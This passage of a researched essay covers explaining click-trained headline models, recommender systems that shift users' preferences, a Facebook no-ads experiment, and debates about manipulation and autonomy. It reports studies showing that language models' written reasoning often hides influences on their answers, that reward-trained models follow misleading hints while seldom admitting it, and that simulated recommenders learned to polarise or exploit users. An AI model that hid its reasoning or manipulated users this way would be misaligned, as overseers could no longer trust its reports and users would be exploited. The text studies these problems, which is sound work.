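where q is the share of headlines without the feature or the share without the label, whichever is smaller. If m is 0.95 and q is 0.9, the two effects differ by at most 5.6 percentage points, so a feature worth 16 points has a label worth at least 10. If m is only 0.8, they can differ by 22 points and the guarantee is useless. Labels are often that loose, which is why the test on new headlines matters more than the proof.

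The wording of a label makes a large difference. In a separate test on restaurant reviews, the researchers wrote ten labels for each of 20 features and compared the most accurate labels with the least accurate ones for the same features. The best set explained 76 percent of the variation in star ratings, and the worst explained 61 percent. For example, one feature responded to disputes over bills and refunds, but a vaguer label for it, about managers responding to a problem, predicted almost nothing.

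Other researchers have had disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. *Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, accepts that these tools may be a poor way to act on known concepts but argues that they are good at discovering unknown ones. Researchers can drop an unreliable feature because its label will fail on new data. A run on 200,000 restaurant reviews took about 20 minutes and cost about a dollar, so a shop with enough of its own records could try the method.

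### How much the sentences leave out

Movva and colleagues report accuracy as an AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Given one pair that the first headline won and one that it lost, the AUC is the chance that the model rates the first headline more likely to win in the pair it won. The 20 sentences score 0.69. Five hypotheses from Batista and Ross score 0.59, and adding the 15 successful sentences to them raises the score to 0.70.

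The distance between a model and the best description of it can serve as a measure of what remains unexplained:

unexplained share = (model's score − description's score) / (model's score − score for guessing).

In HypotheSAEs, the largest loss came at the first step, where a model using all the autoencoder's features scored 0.08 lower than one using the embeddings directly. If the later steps lost nothing, the direct model scored about 0.77, which is 0.27 above the chance score of 0.5, and the unexplained share is 0.08 / 0.27, or about 30 percent. If the later steps also lost something, the share is higher.

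That figure probably overstates how much the sentences capture, because a model using embeddings is far from the best. On Jung and An's pairs, such a model beat guessing by 24.7 points, while the click-trained language model beat guessing by 37.4. If those proportions carried over, the 20 sentences would account for a little under half of what the best model has learned. This is a rough guess, since the two studies used different pairs, embeddings and measures. A proper comparison would score the best model and the sentences on the same headlines.

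Movva and colleagues had a language model decide which sentences applied to each headline, then used a regression to work out how much weight to give each answer. A copywriter who receives only the sentences doesn't have those weights. To find out how much the sentences alone help, researchers would need to test people, for example by asking them to pick winning headlines with and without the sentences.

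A gap doesn't prove that the missing knowledge is impossible to put into words. Movva and colleagues suggest that their roughly 14,000 headlines may have been too few to train a better autoencoder. When they applied the method to speeches in the US Congress, turning features into sentences lost nothing. The loss came from keeping only 20 of 4,096 features, so a longer list would have done better. But a list of a thousand small rules would be of little use to a shopkeeper, even if each rule were in plain English.

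### Why the strategy may stay opaque

For several reasons, some of what a model learned from the archive may be hard to explain to people, even though people wrote all the headlines and made all the clicks.

People often act on knowledge that they can't state. A reader who skips a headline may have no idea what put her off. This makes it hard to discover a strategy by interviewing readers, but researchers can still find it in their behaviour. Jung and An found that headlines with a question mark tend to lose, while the untrained Qwen model, asked to choose as a reader, leaned towards them. Nobody needed to explain her dislike of questions for the pattern to appear in the clicks. (Whether readers would also claim to like such headlines is unknown, because the study didn't ask them.)

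Training also rewards predicting which headlines work, whatever the reason they do. Questions may put readers off because they sound like teasing, or because the answer seems obvious. Either explanation would produce the same clicks, so a model can predict them without distinguishing between the two. HypoGeniC, a rival method that Movva and colleagues tested, has a language model propose hypotheses from examples. One hypothesis described a rhetorical question that "may disengage the reader". The part about questions fits the data, but the disengagement is the language model's guess. New experiments could test such explanations by comparing different kinds of question. The obstacle is serious for anyone who wants to know why a headline works, but much less so for someone who only wants to know which headlines do.

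A harder problem is that the skill seems to consist of many small effects. None of the 15 successful sentences has an AUC above 0.58 by itself. The one about photographs has the largest effect, but its AUC is only 0.51 because few headlines mention photographs. Jung and An also removed every pair containing a question mark from their embedding model's training data. The model's accuracy on such pairs fell only from 77.9 to 77.4 percent, so it must have been relying mostly on other things.

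There is less evidence that these effects combine in complicated ways. When Jung and An left the Qwen model unchanged and fitted a simple weighted sum to its internal numbers, they got 81.3 percent of the pairs right, compared with 87.4 percent for the trained model. So simple addition can predict clicks well, but it uses numbers that a language model has already computed from the whole headline, and those numbers are unlabeled.

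The audience can change too. Upworthy's success led other publishers to copy its style, which came to be called clickbait, and *Linguistic effects on news headline success* recounts how Facebook changed its recommendations in 2016 to limit the spread of such headlines. Jung and An used their embedding model to test whether rules learned in 2013 still worked in 2015. The model lost 3.3 points when trained only on headlines written before late June 2013, and 1.9 points when trained on an equally small sample of recent headlines. Most of the loss therefore came from having less data, and the rest could be chance.

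Differences between audiences seem to matter more than the passage of two years. Batista and Ross found that mentioning videos or other multimedia raised engagement in one of their two settings and lowered it in the other. On a news site that Jung and An also studied, a trained model picked the article a reader clicked 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent for guessing. When it also had the titles the reader had clicked before, it was right 38.2 percent of the time. A sentence about what works on the average reader omits those individual differences. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains that the second step of HypotheSAEs can take other facts into account, so researchers could look for separate rules for separate groups.

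### The case that it is ordinary salesmanship

Little in the table of hypotheses would surprise an experienced newspaper editor. Embarrassment, shock and pictures have sold papers for a long time. Other studies of the archive have also reached familiar conclusions. *Reading dies in complexity* reports that readers prefer simple writing, and Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) describes research in which sad words did more to attract clicks than angry or frightening ones. The bookshop's chatbots also did best with techniques any shop assistant could use, namely caveats and faint praise.

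Opus 5.5 was not specifically trained on the click records, but it scored 22.1 points above guessing, about 60 percent of the trained model's lead. This suggests that more than half of the skill may be available to anyone who has read widely about what people like to click. The share could be lower, because Opus 5.5's general training may have included the archive.

This is a good argument that the models haven't discovered a secret technique. It is a weaker argument that nothing remains to be explained, because a method that produces sentences can only find what a sentence can express. The language model that names the features will also tend to choose familiar concepts. And a model that only picks among headlines written by people can't learn a tactic that no writer has tried. Facebook's ad system did go beyond ordinary salesmanship when it sorted audiences by images too faint for anyone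 to see, though it was choosing viewers, not persuading them.

### Scores, notices and stated reasons

Companies usually offer something easier to produce than a description of a strategy, such as feature attribution, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs. SHAP, a popular method, averages how much each input changes the prediction across every order in which the inputs could be added.

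Suppose a model gives a headline a 50 percent chance of winning, 56 percent if "shocked" is added, 50 percent if "you" is added, and 54 percent if both are. Adding "shocked" raises the chance by 6 points if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 5. Adding "you" changes the chance by 0 points if it is added first and −2 if it is added second, so its score is −1. The two scores add up to the 4-point rise. But a copywriter would want to know that "you" has no effect alone and lowers the chance only beside "shocked", and the scores don't show that.

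This can be a serious weakness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model would behave if an input changed. The proof shows that this can happen with sufficiently flexible models, but not how often it does. An engineer who wants to know how a model's output would change without the word "you" is safer deleting the word and running the model again.

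Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices have a different weakness, because Facebook decides what goes into them. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, bought ads and compared the notices with the targeting they had chosen. Beyond basics such as age and location, a notice named at most one of the targeted traits, seemingly the most common one. An advertiser who targeted people with a rare illness could therefore hide this by also requiring something common, such as an interest in music. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) made a similar criticism, that users usually saw only the most innocuous criteria.

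The notices now also list the user's own activities. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) points out that this list is produced by machine-learning models similar to those that help deliver the ads. A user who wants to know what one model did is therefore getting another model's estimate. The same audit found that most notices on ads for local businesses didn't mention location, even though location is very important to such businesses.

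A language model can also explain itself in words. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how often such explanations mention what influenced the model's answer. The researchers put hints into test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

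The researchers then trained models in settings where following a misleading hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint in nearly every case, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Training on clicks also rewards the result, so the model's reasoning can leave out how the model achieved it. The models in that study are now old, but the problem persisted in the Old Bailey experiments of 2026, where training for persuasion made models worse at recognising which of their own claims they had invented. Even a model that answered sincerely could therefore mislead.

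However, a model's description of itself can still be useful. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose risky gambles, using examples that never included words such as "risk", and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A model trained on clicks might also be able to describe some of what it learned about headlines. Researchers could treat its answer as another hypothesis and test it on new headlines, as they would the labels from an autoencoder.

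### People don't always know their reasons either

It would be unfair to demand self-knowledge from machines that people lack themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

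In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked supermarket customers to taste two jams, pick one, taste it again and explain why they liked it. The jars had a hidden compartment at each end, which let the researchers serve the rejected jam for the second taste. They did the same with the smell of teas. Customers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Many who missed one showed what psychologists call choice blindness, giving reasons for preferring the option they had just rejected.

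Nisbett and Wilson thought that people give accurate reasons for what they do when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A woman who says she bought the cheaper shoes because they were cheaper is probably right. People are less accurate about causes that don't look like reasons, and many of the small regularities that a click-trained model learns may be of that kind.

Choosing by position is easier to detect in a model than in a shopper. A researcher can't make a shopper forget the stockings and choose again with the pairs rearranged, but can give a model the same two headlines in both orders. Jung and An did this with a version of Qwen3-8B tuned to follow instructions, asking it which headline it would click. It chose the same headline both times in only 26.7 percent of the pairs. In the rest, it chose by position, much like the shoppers.

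## Simulated recommenders that change what users want

The models trained on Upworthy's tests treat readers' tastes as fixed, which is reasonable for a headline that somebody sees once. But a shop or a video app may serve the same person for years, and what it shows her can change what she wants later. If the recommender's objective covers a long enough period, training can favour these induced preference shifts even though nobody asked for them.

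### Two products over twenty weeks

Suppose a shop can promote one of two products to a customer each week. Product A has a 10 percent chance of a sale every week. Product B has a 4 percent chance for the first five weeks, after which the customer has developed a taste for it and the chance rises to 20 percent.

A system with a one-week objective promotes A. Over 20 weeks, A brings 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 expected sales and B brings 5 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.20 = 3.2, so a system with a 20-week objective promotes B. The two products' total expected sales are equal after eight weeks, at 0.8 each.

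The system doesn't need a concept of taste to find this out. Many reinforcement-learning systems estimate the value of an action as

value = immediate reward + γ × value of what follows,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much next week's reward counts compared with this week's. If γ is 0.9, a customer who already likes B is worth 0.20 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.0 discounted sales. Promoting B in the fifth week is therefore worth 0.04 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.84. The estimate for the fourth week builds on that one and comes to 1.70, and so on back to the first week, when promoting B is worth 1.34. Promoting A every week is worth only 1.0. To learn this, the system just needs records of some customers who saw B for five weeks in a row.

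The customer may be glad of his new taste, as people often are when they come to enjoy jazz or running, but the objective counts his purchases whether or not he is.

Researchers have mostly studied these long-run effects in simulations. As *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains, simulations let them isolate one mechanism and follow it over long periods. Researchers also know a simulated user's true tastes, because they set those tastes themselves.

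### Polarising readers to win later clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated five readers who each received 30 political articles, one at a time. Each reader consisted of three click probabilities, one each for left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. For the "strong left" reader these were 40, 10 and 10 percent. The recommender earned a point for every click and had access only to counts of what it had shown and what the reader had clicked.

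With left-leaning readers, the trained system tried out centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which these readers seldom clicked, before switching to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-leaning readers. It gave the centrist what he liked.

The detour increased total clicks because, under the simulation's rules, an article from the other side made partisan readers more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. For the strong-left reader, each right-wing article was expected to get 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing one, so showing seven or eight of them lost a little over two clicks. The system would recover that loss if the reader's chance of clicking rose from 40 to about 55 percent for the last 15 articles.

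Kasirzadeh and Evans took the rule from research on social media users but call their version greatly simplified. They also tried a crude alternative that showed random articles for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best click rate. It earned a similar number of clicks, although some of its random choices would have polarised readers by accident. They find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy anyway. But the result suggests that a designer could have ruled out deliberate polarisation without losing many clicks.

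They call this behaviour user tampering. By their definition, a system does it if it would have learned to recommend something else when recommendations couldn't change users' tastes. A researcher can test for this in a simulation by removing the effect on tastes and retraining the system, but can't remove that effect in real readers.

### Selection can favour patience

An obvious precaution is to reward the system only for short-term results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this can fail. In one test, an action earned half a point immediately but lost a full point in the next round. Learners trained only on the current round's reward almost always chose that action.

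The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies the training settings. In large populations, the learners often gave up the half point. A learner that always gives it up scores 0 per round, while one that always takes it scores −0.5, so selection favored the learners that gave it up. Each learner's own training still took no account of the future.

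Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose objective was to predict which article a user would click. Its users came in several types, each with its own interests and loyalty to the service. Whenever the system put a topic at the top of the page, the user's interest in that topic grew. Types of user who liked the top article came back more often, and the others less often. The system could therefore raise its accuracy by learning about its users or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

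With selection among 20 learners, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. Better accuracy alone doesn't explain the larger changes. Above 60 percent accuracy, users' interests changed more with selection than without it, even at the same level of accuracy, though below 60 percent they changed less. The simulation was built so that recommendations would change users' tastes, so the experiment shows only that selection can enlarge the change.

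Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners between separate groups of users, so that if one learner changed its users' tastes, another would get the benefit. This worked well in the half-point test but failed in the news service.

### A penalty for changing tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to penalize recommenders for changing users' tastes. Each simulated user had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and liked items that pointed the same way. Users' tastes gradually shifted toward ones they expected the system to satisfy. The system's objective was engagement, measured by how well the items a user chose matched her taste at the time.

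Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to please. The researchers designed the simulation this way so that a long-term objective would reward manipulation. The long-horizon system pushed most users toward one small region of the circle. A system that looked only one step ahead pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

For the penalty, Carroll and colleagues also scored the chosen items against two other sets of tastes, those the user started with and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalised objective weights all three scores equally. Higher numbers in the table mean a better match.

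| System | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system satisfied its users best, but only when judged by the tastes they had acquired from using it. Judged by their original tastes, the items they chose had no value to them. The penalty corrected this but reduced the system's engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it could matter to a company that sells advertising.

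A real company can't look up anyone's original tastes. The researchers therefore trained a model on 7,500 histories to infer tastes from choices, and used it to produce simulated users for training the recommender. The penalised system still did far better than the unpenalised one when checked against the true tastes. The model overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score, at 7.17 instead of 3.36, but it ranked the two systems correctly, which may be enough to choose between them. The method also depends on an assumption about how people with given tastes choose, and real people are more complicated than simulated users represented as points on a circle.

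Language models can play the users instead, so nobody has to write a rule for how tastes change. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users tended to rate action and horror films higher after a system had recommended only those genres, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. But a language model may only be repeating what it has read about people. The simulated customers of the Chinese matchmaking service were also much keener than the real ones.

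### How close deployed systems come

Some platforms already optimize for long-term value. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used by the Chinese video company Kuaishou on the live-streaming feed of its Kwai app. The system estimates how much each viewer-streamer pair will be worth over all their future encounters, as the viewer goes from clicking to following to sending paid gifts. It uses this estimate to adjust the streamer's place in the ranking.

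Kuaishou tested the system between July and October 2024, giving it to more than 20 million users. Revenue rose by 38.6 percent (95 percent interval 13 to 60 percent), while the number of people who sent gifts each week rose by 5.4 percent. If nearly all the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about 30 percent more.

This looks a lot like promoting product B, since the system's stated purpose is to strengthen the tie between viewer and streamer. But the money could also have come from matching viewers with streamers they would have liked anyway. Li and colleagues did not measure whether viewers' tastes changed. They want to apply the method to shoppers and merchants next.

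Other systems optimise over a shorter period or pursue a different goal. The recommender in *RecoMind* (2025) optimises a single session, which leaves less time to change a lasting taste. It was tested on 40 million users of a video platform and increased the number of videos that people watched for at least ten seconds by 15.8 percent. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender that optimises for lasting listening habits and now serves hundreds of millions of people. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), companies generally confine reinforcement learning to a narrow part of a larger system, as Kuaishou did. This makes it harder to carry out a strategy as elaborate as the one in the political simulation, but adjusting the ranking can still change what people see.

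Meta's ad auction, by contrast, scores the predicted response to one showing of an ad, so it resembles the one-week objective. An advertiser could make the objective longer-term by valuing each new customer at what she will spend over several years. The system could meet that objective by finding people already likely to come back, without making anyone more loyal.

Randomised tests might put pressure on a short-sighted system too, because a company that tries several versions, keeps the best and builds the next ones on it is doing something similar to population-based training. In the shop, a five-week test would favour A by 0.5 sales to 0.2. A test longer than eight weeks would favour B, and if the engineers looked only at the final week, six weeks would be enough.

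The comparison with population-based training has limits. The news simulation applied selection every ten steps and served one user per step, whereas a company's test usually needs thousands of users. If the company also reassigns its users for each test, other versions also benefit from any change that one version has made to users' tastes.

Some versions will also be selected by chance. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an automated system that proposes and tries out changes to a recommender, while people keep control of the tests on live users. Sometimes a change won a comparison by luck and became the baseline for later ones, which created apparent progress that could not be reproduced. So repeated testing could in principle favour versions that change users' tastes, but how strongly it does so in practice is unknown.

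### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The closest recent evidence, from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), supports a different explanation. A large short-video platform wanted people to spend less time on it late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest, but only for randomly chosen users.

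Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for weeks after the platform removed the boost. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The campaign supplied the missing records, and the recommender continued to recommend related videos afterwards.

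On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same and the recommender learned what they were. The experiment still shows that a short push can have lasting effects through a system's own learning, even against its owner's intentions. It also shows why increased use is poor evidence that users' tastes have changed.

No field study seems to have clearly shown yet that a recommender with a long-term objective changes what people want. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to a recommender with either a long-term or a short-term objective for several months, then letting both groups choose from the same random selection of items. If the groups chose differently, the objective would have changed their preferences, or at least their habits.

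### Which changes are acceptable

Even with perfect measurements, a company would have to decide which changes to prevent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Showing him a conspiracy theory at each of three steps therefore earns 100 points in total.

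Most people would side with the original Bob. But if the videos were piano lessons, the same numbers could describe a boy who hates practising at first and is later grateful for it. A system can't distinguish these two kinds of influence from the ratings alone.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | Difficulty |
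|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early tastes |
| The person she would have become without the system | Can't help her do better than that, and may still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, if her tastes develop as they would have without the system | May permit little except doing nothing |
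| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One version of her, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version of her | Often permits only doing nothing |

A company that shortens its recommender's objective to protect people's tastes may expose them to more clickbait. Clickbait attracts clicks now but erodes trust later, so a system optimized only for the next step will use it, while one optimized over a longer period may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say this was among YouTube's motives for exploring longer objectives.

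Relying on the person's original wishes can also harm them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

The last and most cautious rule in the table allows a system to influence someone only if every version of her, before and after, would consider the result at least as good as having no system. Some teaching might pass that test. Bob's conspiracy theories fail it, and the piano lessons would too if the boy's present self had a veto.

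Several of the rules also depend on knowing how a person would have changed without the system. The 2022 simulations used random recommendations to approximate this, but someone without a video app wouldn't watch random videos. They might watch television, where other companies would be trying to influence them, or take up whatever their friends were doing.

Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose wishes count. Similarly, a company could measure how far each new version of its recommender moves customers' tastes from a baseline, and have people review any version that moves them unusually far. The reviewers would still have to decide whether a customer who now buys B every fifth week has found something he enjoys or picked up an expensive habit.

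## Facebook users who saw no ads, and the argument about autonomy

Simulations show that years of optimised selling might change people, but finding out whether it does takes a long experiment with real users. Facebook has been running one since 2013. It keeps ads out of the newsfeeds of a randomly chosen 0.5 percent of its users, who don't know they are in a test. In 2022, that was about 14.5 million of Facebook's 2.9 billion users.

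*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compares how much users who saw no ads and ordinary users value Facebook, and finds almost no difference. This is good evidence about how much the ads bother people, but much weaker evidence about whether the ads change what people want.

### The price of a month without Facebook

In March and April 2022, the researchers surveyed Facebook users in 13 countries, including the United States, Mexico, Germany and Japan. Each person got one offer, chosen at random between $5 and $100, to stop using Facebook for a month. Some of those who accepted would later receive the money if they stayed off Facebook, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. Someone who valued a month of Facebook at $30, for example, could lose out by accepting $20 or refusing $40.

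Nobody had to name a price. The researchers worked out the typical price from the refusals by fitting a curve in which people become less likely to refuse as the offer rises:

log-odds of refusing = a − b × ln(offer).

The log-odds are zero when half of people refuse, so the median price is e^(a/b). With invented values of a = 3.5 and b = 1, the median price is about $33, and a quarter of people would refuse even $100.

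| | Usual ads | No ads in the newsfeed |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 39,717 | 13,449 |
| Median price for a month | $31.04 | $31.95 |
| 95 percent interval | $29.53 to $32.56 | $30.26 to $33.63 |

The group sizes come from an earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) and include 83 people the researchers later dropped because of faulty records.

People without ads wanted about 90 cents more, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.43). The data are consistent with ads lowering the median price by as much as $3.06 or raising it by as much as $1.25. (The 2025 version labels this interval the other way round, which doesn't fit its own medians.) Even a $3.06 loss is less than Facebook earned per user on average at the time, about $5 a month in Europe and $16 in the United States and Canada. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that either the ads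 bother people very little or benefits, such as finding useful products, offset the annoyance.

The ads reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9.4 percent, perhaps by sending them to other websites or replacing posts that would have held their attention longer. People without ads spent more time there but did not clearly value Facebook more, which is a reason not to treat time as a measure of what a service is worth.

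A short test might have missed such effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, that varied the number of audio ads for 21 months. More ads led people to listen less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested.

The Facebook study has two weaknesses. Fewer than 5% of people who saw the invitation answered the question about leaving, although the researchers weighted the answers to represent all users. Meta emailed real offers to 381 people who had accepted, and only 113 of them completed the month, so some people may have underestimated how much they would miss Facebook. These problems matter less for the comparison if they affected both groups equally.

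The researchers' claim that everyone in the no-ads group had always been without newsfeed ads is also doubtful, because more than half of the people in each group had joined Facebook over 11 years before the survey, and the experiment was only nine years old. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth used to.

### What the price leaves out

The survey asked about Facebook, so a bad purchase could affect users' answers only if they connected it with Facebook. A man who pays $20 too much for shoes after seeing an ad may never realize it, in which case he has no reason to value Facebook less.

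People's answers also reflect the tastes they have now. Suppose ads have taught a woman to want new running shoes every season. She may value Facebook more because it shows her the latest ones. If that cancels out her annoyance at the other ads, her price will be the same as if the ads had never affected her. So the medians could be similar even if ads had changed people's tastes a lot.

The people without newsfeed ads saw ads on other websites, and they had friends who bought things because of ads. Facebook also still chose which posts and videos they saw. A median can also fail to show harm to a minority. If ads led one user in a hundred into ruinous debt, the median price would hardly change.

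### Four premises about selling and autonomy

The argument that commercial optimisation erodes autonomy combines claims from several authors. It has four premises.

1. A system that optimises for sales will find the people and moments for which judgement is weak.
2. Buyers often don't notice the influence, so they can't allow for it.
3. Their responses train the system, which then repeats and strengthens whatever worked.
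4. This happens in much of daily life, for years.

If all this is true, the argument goes, people will gradually become less able to form their own aims and act on them.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo argues for the first premise in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). The paper starts from Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar's 1999 argument that companies exploit mental habits most people share. For example, a price of $9.99 seems closer to $9 than to $10. Companies that refuse to exploit these habits may lose business to those that do.

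Calo adds that companies with enough data can look for one person's weaknesses and wait for the right moment to exploit them. In his example, a man who is trying not to snack gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop just when he is least able to resist. The example was hypothetical in 2014. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal documents about Facebook's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. According to Susser and colleagues, Facebook said it had never used this information to target ads, but it did not deny that it could.

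Calo mostly has in mind companies that deliberately study their customers' weaknesses. A system that learns from customers' responses may exploit those weaknesses without anyone planning it, as the chat assistant did when it singled out gullible users. Real sales systems could plausibly do the same, but that assistant's users were simulated, and nobody knows how often this happens with real customers.

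Susser and colleagues supply the second premise. They accept that a psychiatrist may advertise on a health website, but they object if the ads go to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when those people probably feel worst, because they are unlikely to realise why the ad appeared when it did.

Susser and colleagues hold that autonomy requires competence, which is the ability to think a choice through and act on it, and authenticity, which means that a person would endorse her reasons if she reflected on them. Hidden influence can interfere with both. Most of the bookshop's readers noticed no bias in the chatbot that was told to persuade, so the premise that the influence is hidden holds in at least that setting. The argument doesn't apply to all selling, and Susser and colleagues accept that some targeted ads simply inform people.

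For the third premise, AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises an analysis by Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman, who describe a feedback loop between a learning system and its user. Suppose a man buys lottery tickets when he is lonely on Friday nights. The system learns to show him lottery ads on Fridays, he buys more tickets, and the new records make the next ads even more likely. They warn that such a loop can reinforce a weakness and steer people away from what benefits them, as in addiction. Negative feedback might help, for instance if the system showed fewer lottery ads as the man's spending rose. They argue that such loops are possible, but finding out whether they are common in sales systems requires measurement.

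The fourth premise is about scale. Shoshana Zuboff calls the use of information technology to influence people "behavior modification". As Susser and colleagues describe her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she thinks this practice has become so central to the economy that a new era has begun. They share many of her worries but consider her concept too broad for a precise analysis. Billions of people use these systems every day, but that doesn't show how much the systems change any of them.

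### Does manipulation reduce autonomy?

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if hidden influence makes people less autonomous. Susser and colleagues treat this step as nearly automatic, but *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that it isn't.

Klenk and Hancock imagine a woman called Cordula who uses an app to free herself from social expectations. The app reminds her of her goals and encourages her to question her motives. She drops several old friends, starts preparing for a triathlon and endorses these changes after careful reflection. Klenk and Hancock think she is autonomous by the usual standards but still seems manipulated because the app has so much power over her.

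Susser and colleagues could reply that the app works openly, so by their definition it doesn't manipulate her. The example convinces only people who already think manipulation can happen openly. But this reply doesn't answer Klenk and Hancock's other point, that whether years of online influence reduce people's autonomy is a question of fact, which "requires empirical testing" and can't be answered by a definition.

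### One bad purchase and a gradual loss

A single purchase can harm someone without affecting her autonomy in any lasting way, for example if she pays too much or buys something she doesn't need. Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on how poorly targeted ads can expose people to irrelevant or more expensive products. Calo prefers to discuss such harms because it is hard to say where a loss of autonomy begins. He points out that an impulse purchase or an emotional sales pitch doesn't usually threaten autonomy in any deep sense.

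Susser and colleagues consider the lost money a symptom of a deeper harm. Someone who secretly gets a man to eat better and exercise more has improved his health but has still interfered with how he makes decisions. They think this harm is sometimes worth accepting, for example to save a life. Their main worry about online manipulation is that it could become routine.

A harm can be routine without growing. Suppose manipulative ads make a woman overpay by $2 on 10 of the 100 purchases she makes each year. She loses $20 a year, or $200 in ten years. If she still overpays on 10 purchases in the tenth year, she is no easier to fool than before. Her judgement has eroded only if earlier ads have made her more vulnerable, so that she now overpays on, say, 20 purchases out of 100.

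Counting mistakes would not reveal a change in what she wants. If ads have led her to want things she once considered a waste of money, she may regret fewer purchases than before. She has made no mistake by her new standards, so any harm must lie in how she acquired them.

### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Long before machine learning, economists argued about wants that come from sellers. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith imagines a man whose demons give him a passion each morning for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. We might applaud his efforts to find these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and they tried harder each time he satisfied them, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith believed that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, and that such wants can't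 be urgent. Lipton, in *The Mythology of Affluence*, quotes him as saying that a person's urgent wants "must be original with himself".

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that this doesn't follow. Probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, he wrote, and people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. He would never have wanted Jane Austen's novels if nobody had written them. Schools deliberately teach children to like literature, and few people think this makes literature worthless.

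Hayek's point holds however a company sells. A runner's love of a particular shoe can be her own even if a chatbot first suggested it. Susser and colleagues agree that people form their aims among other people, but they object only to hidden methods. A teacher who reads a poem aloud lets the pupils judge it for themselves, whereas a shop that waits until a customer is tired before making an offer is trying to avoid her judgement.

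Hayek also made the factual claim that no company can determine what its customers want, because each company is only one influence among many and customers can choose among rival offers. He thought that even if each customer heard from just one seller, the example of other people would soon offset any harm. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could deliberately determine people's wants.

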